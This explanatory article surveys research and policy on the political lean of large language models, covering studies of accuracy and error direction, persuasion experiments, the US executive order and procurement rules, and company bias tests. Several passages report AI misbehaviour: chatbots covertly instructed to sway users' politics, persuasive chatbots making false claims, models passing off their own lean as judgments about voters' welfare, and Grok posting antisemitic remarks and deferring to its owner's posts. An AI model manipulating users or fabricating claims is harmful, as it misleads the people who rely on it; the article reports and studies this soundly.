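*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test of two bots, one built to lean left and the other to lean right. The left-leaning bot correctly labeled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines, and the right-leaning bot 80 to 86 percent. The two were closer on false headlines. The rightward push reduced accuracy, but the right-leaning bot was still correct most of the time.

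### Does the lean fade on questions of value?

If the lean follows expert consensus, it should fade on questions that evidence can't settle and shift to the right where experts side with the right. Models' mistakes should also favor the left and the right about equally, because the evidence isn't what causes them.

The lean persists on questions of value. *IssueBench* (2025), a large test of how models write about political issues, compared their positions with those of American voters on 20 issues and found that every model was closer to Democrats. All of the models overwhelmingly supported legal same-sex marriage, which is almost entirely a question of value.

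In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated policies on which experts broadly agree from contested ones, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku for a yes or no on each. The models' answers on the contested policies were more often liberal than conservative.

The study then had the models represent 100 American voters, invented by GPT-4o, in two ways. A "delegate" predicts how the voter would vote. A "trustee" estimates how each outcome would affect the voter's welfare and votes accordingly. When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, their votes moved toward the models' own default answers. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. For Republican voters, agreement with the models' defaults on contested policies rose from 19 to 62 percent. These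 results show that a model can present its own lean as a judgment about somebody's interests, on subjects with no expert consensus. They don't show what real Republicans would want, because the voters were invented.

In tests on Swiss politics, models leaned left more clearly on general questions than on actual decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire, and they agreed most with politicians on the left. When nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, their votes placed them near the center. Two of the nine voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks more like caution than a political preference.

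### Does it turn right where experts do?

Fulay and colleagues also tested five subjects with a strong expert consensus: carbon emissions, vaccination, water fluoridation, genetically modified food and free trade. All four models' default answers matched the experts on all five. Parts of the left have long opposed genetically modified food and free trade, so a model that simply repeated left-wing positions would probably have disagreed with the experts on those two.

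This supports the view that models follow experts, but evidence from only two subjects is limited. GPT-4o mini's support on both varied with the wording. Also, many Republicans now favor tariffs, so supporting free trade no longer places a model on the right.

### Which way do the errors fall?

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* provides the best data on errors. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) began with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each stating whether one thing raised another, lowered it, had no clear effect on it, or had mixed effects. Without seeing the results, four LLMs labeled what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. If the minimum wage rises, for example, the free-market supporter would expect less hiring, while the supporter of intervention would expect employment to hold up. The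 researchers kept 878 findings where the two expectations differed and one matched the published result. Two economics professors checked a sample of the labels and accepted at least 93 percent.

Twenty models then predicted the results from a description of each study's setting.

| | Finding fits the pro-government view | Finding fits the pro-market view |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, all 878 findings | 70.3% | 59.8% |
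| Average accuracy, matched for subject and difficulty | 69.0% | 59.5% |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the pro-government findings. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and, barely, Gemini 3 Flash, did better on the pro-market ones. The gap was about 20 points in health care but 1 point in trade, and the newest models tended to have smaller gaps than older ones. In the two Qwen models that the researchers tested before and after fine-tuning, the base versions already had gaps of about 10 and 12 points, and fine-tuning widened them to 20 and 16.

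Part of this may come from the literature, since 57.7 percent of the 878 findings fit the pro-government view. A model that had learned only that percentage, and guessed the pro-government answer 57.7 percent of the time, would be right on 57.7 percent of the pro-government findings and 42.3 percent of the pro-market ones. That 15-point gap is larger than the real one, but the model's mistakes would still balance, with about 214 in each direction.

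The real models' mistakes were fairly close to balanced. Mistakes toward the pro-government side exceeded those toward the pro-market side by an average of 2.3 percent of all mistakes for commercial models such as GPT and Claude, and 7.3 percent for open models. The errors do tilt left, but by much less than the accuracy gap suggests. A model could produce most of that gap by predicting that new findings will resemble published ones.

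Outside economics, the errors look more like bias. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) found that models' fabrications in answers about news articles leaned left even when the article leaned right. In tests on German politics, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found that GPT rejected false claims linked to the far-right AfD more strongly than those linked to other parties, regardless of its level of knowledge about the subject.

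### Models compared with panels of experts

The most direct test is to put the same questions to models and experts. Gürdal and Torul (2026) did this in *Silicon Experts*, using 885 questions that panels of leading economists had answered since 2011. The 15 models gave the economists' most common answer 45 to 65 percent of the time, and most models came within one step of it on about nine questions in ten. The models did worst on questions where the economists were divided.

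Compared with the economists, the models did not lean clearly left. Ten of the 15 models voted slightly more often with economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favor markets, than with those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. But on questions where the two traditions differ, 14 of the 15 gave reasons closer to those of a simulated Daron Acemoglu, whom the study treats as an interventionist, than to those of a simulated John Cochrane, a free-market economist. The votes are the better evidence because Claude wrote both simulations.

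The models also agreed with each other far more often than the economists did. Two models gave the same answer 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for two economists. Even on the questions that divided economists most, two models agreed 61 percent of the time. Someone who consults several chatbots could therefore easily think a disputed question is settled.

Research on climate policy also suggests that experts can be partial. In *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024) put questions from a survey of almost 800 researchers to that year's ChatGPT. They judged its answers less partial than those of the researchers, whose views varied by discipline and sometimes contradicted the evidence. But ChatGPT seemed to give relevant and irrelevant information equal weight.

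Models' political answers also vary with the language of the question, which is a problem for the view that they follow experts, because the evidence on a policy is the same in every language. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that expert consensus may be one source of the lean, but it found the strongest left-libertarian answers in English and more centrist or right-leaning ones in languages such as Turkish and Romanian.

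### The politics of the experts

Even a model that followed experts perfectly might not satisfy conservatives, because the experts lean left too. In a 2016 article for Econ Journal Watch, Mitchell Langbert, Anthony Quain and Daniel Klein looked up the voter registration of 7,243 professors at 40 leading American universities. Across five fields they found 11.5 Democrats for every Republican. The ratio was 4.5 to one in economics and 33.5 to one in history. None of the five was a natural science, so we can't infer much from these figures about climate scientists or immunologists.

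People usually reply that researchers' politics don't dictate their results, because others can check the data and methods. The economics findings give this some support. Economists are mostly Democrats by these figures, yet 42 percent of the contested findings in the study by Lee and colleagues favored the pro-market view, which is more than economists would have produced if their politics dictated their results.

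But politics can also influence which questions researchers study and which results journals accept, and Lee and colleagues warn that this may have skewed their own set of findings. The 57.7 percent figure alone doesn't show how much of it reflects the economy and how much reflects economists' politics. The reply is also much stronger for measurable effects than for policy advice. Gürdal and Torul cite earlier research that identifies ideology as one of the main reasons economists disagree. When the evidence is thin or the question is partly about values, a model that agrees with most experts may reflect their politics as well as their knowledge.

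## What governments and companies have done about the lean

Experiments show that a politically slanted chatbot can change what its users think and decide. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats discuss little-known policy questions with a chatbot. The participants also played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. In both tasks, people moved toward their chatbot's politics after an average of about five exchanges, even when it leaned against their own party.

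For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. The researchers in both studies had told the chatbots to take a side, so an ordinary default lean probably has a smaller effect in any one conversation.

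A reputation for bias can make a chatbot less useful for correcting errors, even when its answers are accurate. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Among people who received no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Another group first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party and saw a photograph of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less, and they wrote more and argued back more. The warning reduced persuasion among both Democrats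 and Republicans.

### The executive order

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to LLMs that federal agencies buy, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may prefer to change it for everyone.

The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors must therefore be open about any such judgments, which they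 can do by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results. The order discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

The principles can conflict when a factual finding has political associations. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names.

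If a federal employee asks a chatbot whether employers discriminate by race, truth-seeking requires the chatbot to report findings like this one. But the order's opening section lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" as parts of DEI, so an official could read an accurate summary as ideology. A vendor worried about that might train its model to understate such findings, violating the first principle to satisfy the second.

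Supporters of the order can reply that it prohibits only manipulation and intentional partisanship, and that an accurate summary involves neither. Most of the conflict disappears under that reading. But the agency decides which reading applies, and the vendor bears the cost if the agency reads the order differently.

The focus on intent also limits what the order can do about the lean, which can arise without anyone intending it.

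### From the order to contracts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued its guidance on December 11, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memo M-26-04), by OMB director Vought (2025), kept both principles but removed the words "such as DEI". It uses "woke" only when citing the order's title. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared the memo's approach to the way the government treats any high-risk contract.

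Every vendor has to provide an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three. Agencies can request more for sensitive uses, including system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests. Because these requests are optional, an agency can buy an LLM without seeing any measurement of its political lean. The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

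Agencies have interpreted the principles differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) came out on May 8, almost two months after the deadline, and went further than the order. Its contract clause prohibits default answers that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for systematic bias, using pairs of matching prompts where feasible, and fix at their own expense any bias the government finds.

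That clause covers the results of training as well as the developer's intentions, so a model with an accidental lean could violate it. Read literally, it would also be hard to reconcile with accuracy, because truthful answers disadvantage some viewpoints, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies use, moved in the opposite direction. Its draft clause from the spring, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and left out the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see. GSA revised the draft in June, but Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, which represents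 Microsoft and OpenAI among others, argued that LLMs produce answers by probability and cannot guarantee accuracy. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

The industry got much of what it wanted. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments from the version it issued at the end of September. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA also limited what a vendor may owe for removing a model to 25 percent of the affected order. But the government can still run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

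The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change and told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the revisions reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried about the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what is ideological. Officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose answers they disliked.

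GSA's clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The agency planned to add it to its main government-wide purchasing schedule on November 6, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, and gave them contract templates they could adapt to the risk of each purchase. So in late 2026, a company's obligations still depended on which agency was buying.

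The administration has also used "woke" in disputes unrelated to a model's answers. When Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, Trump called the company radical left and "woke" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, according to 商傳媒. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. Trump later said he no longer considered Anthropic a security threat.

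### State officials

Two weeks before the executive order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an inquiry into Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He complained that chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested this might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law, and demanded internal documents about how the companies train their models.

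The inquiry treated the ranking as a matter of historical fact. A ranking depends partly on facts, such as what each president said and did, but also on how much weight people give them, and there is no expert consensus to compare the chatbots with. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, refused to give a ranking. By Bailey's standard, a company could be investigated for a wrong opinion or for declining to give one.

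Colorado lawmakers had acted from the other political direction in 2024, passing a law against discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump criticized the law in a second executive order, signed the day OMB issued its memo, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes for protected groups. The law concerns decisions about individuals, so it would do little to change a chatbot's answers about taxes or abortion.

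### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both judge their models by equal treatment, but they test for it differently.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 on the five signs of bias that conservative critics found unimpressive, where a lower score means less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than its predecessors. All the models did well on calm questions and worse on charged ones. Angry liberal prompts biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

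OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Because most people ask ChatGPT about other things, the rate among political answers could be much higher. If, for example, one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean bias in one political answer out of ten.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and a request for one defending Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

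| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic graded its rivals with its own model, which invites suspicion, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. A bigger problem for the comparison is that Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini did not. In its prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to be even-handed, and it acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably change the scores.

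Newer Claude models have stayed at about the same level. Before the 2026 midterms, Tokenfeed gave scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed similarly to earlier models on bias.

A model can earn a high score by writing equally good essays for both parties and still give only left-leaning arguments when someone asks a plain question. Claude Opus 4.8 often did this in the Washington Post's test, and GPT-5.5 did it even more often, although OpenAI had reported very little bias eight months earlier. The Post used different questions and a different definition of one-sidedness, so its result does not refute either company's figures. But it does mean that a company's own score is of little use for predicting how its chatbot will do on someone else's test.

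Neither company's test checks whether answers are true. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so a model can answer unequivocally on vaccines, but none of its five measures would detect a balanced answer full of errors. Anthropic instructs Claude to be factually accurate, but its even-handedness score rewards giving similarly strong evidence for both sides. When the evidence strongly favors one side, a model could lose points for saying so, or keep them by overstating the weaker case.

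### Meta and xAI

Meta has gone furthest in accepting that the lean is a fault. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it blamed training data for the lean and said it aimed to remove bias from its models. By its figures, Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and answered with a strong political lean half as often, at about the same rate as Grok. Meta did not release the questions, so outsiders could not check whether the answers had become more accurate or just more cautious.

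Llama 4 did much worse on Anthropic's test, ranking last on even-handedness and refusing 9 percent of requests, more than any other model. Some of that result depends on which model does the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

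xAI's declared standard is truth. In practice, the company has often tried to change Grok's politics through its instructions. In early July 2025 it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

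xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness. It later blamed a code update, active for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it copied extremist users. Days later, people noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question. xAI responded with an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

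The New York Times compared versions of Grok that summer and found that, by July 11, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. On about a third, mostly about social issues, the answers had moved left. System instructions are a crude way to control a model's politics. Grok's later results vary by test. It scored near the top for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, but its answers in the Post's were often one-sided to the left. Musk had promised a more truthful Grok, and neither result shows whether it is.

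### Whether neutrality is possible

Many scholars of language and AI ethics think the neutrality these efforts aim for does not exist. The linguist Philip Seargeant told TechCrunch in 2025 that pure objectivity is a fantasy because language is never neutral. For example, a chatbot writing about abortion has to choose a term such as "fetus" or "unborn child", and either will sound partisan to someone.

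Other critics object that a neutral position is a midpoint between positions that somebody has to choose. OpenAI drew many of its topics from the platforms of the main American parties and wrote the neutral questions itself. In one set of questions about family values, the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?" A feminist might reply that this question already accepts a conservative framing, while a conservative might find nothing wrong with it. The midpoint also varies by country and moves whenever a party changes its position. If one party adopted a false belief, a model that tracked the midpoint would have to become less accurate.

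In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues accept most of this, but they draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Even if no answer is perfectly neutral, some are more neutral than others, and developers can aim for those. A model can decline to take a side, set out several reasonable views, or state openly that its answer has a slant. Users can also choose among models with different politics. Each method has drawbacks. For example, refusals withhold information, and setting out several views can give a weak claim more credit than it deserves.

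The Hoover and Stanford experiment supports the reply, since readers saw less slant when models were given a short instruction to be neutral. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure users' perceptions and use them to adjust their models. That approach would suit questions of value better than questions of fact, where readers may see slant in a true answer they dislike.

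Publishing a test lets other people challenge its midpoint, though it doesn't make that midpoint correct. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic who thinks the prompt pairs are badly chosen can replace them and rerun the test. OpenAI's report includes only sample questions and a shortened version of the grader's instructions, so critics can dispute the company's definition of bias but can't reproduce its scores.
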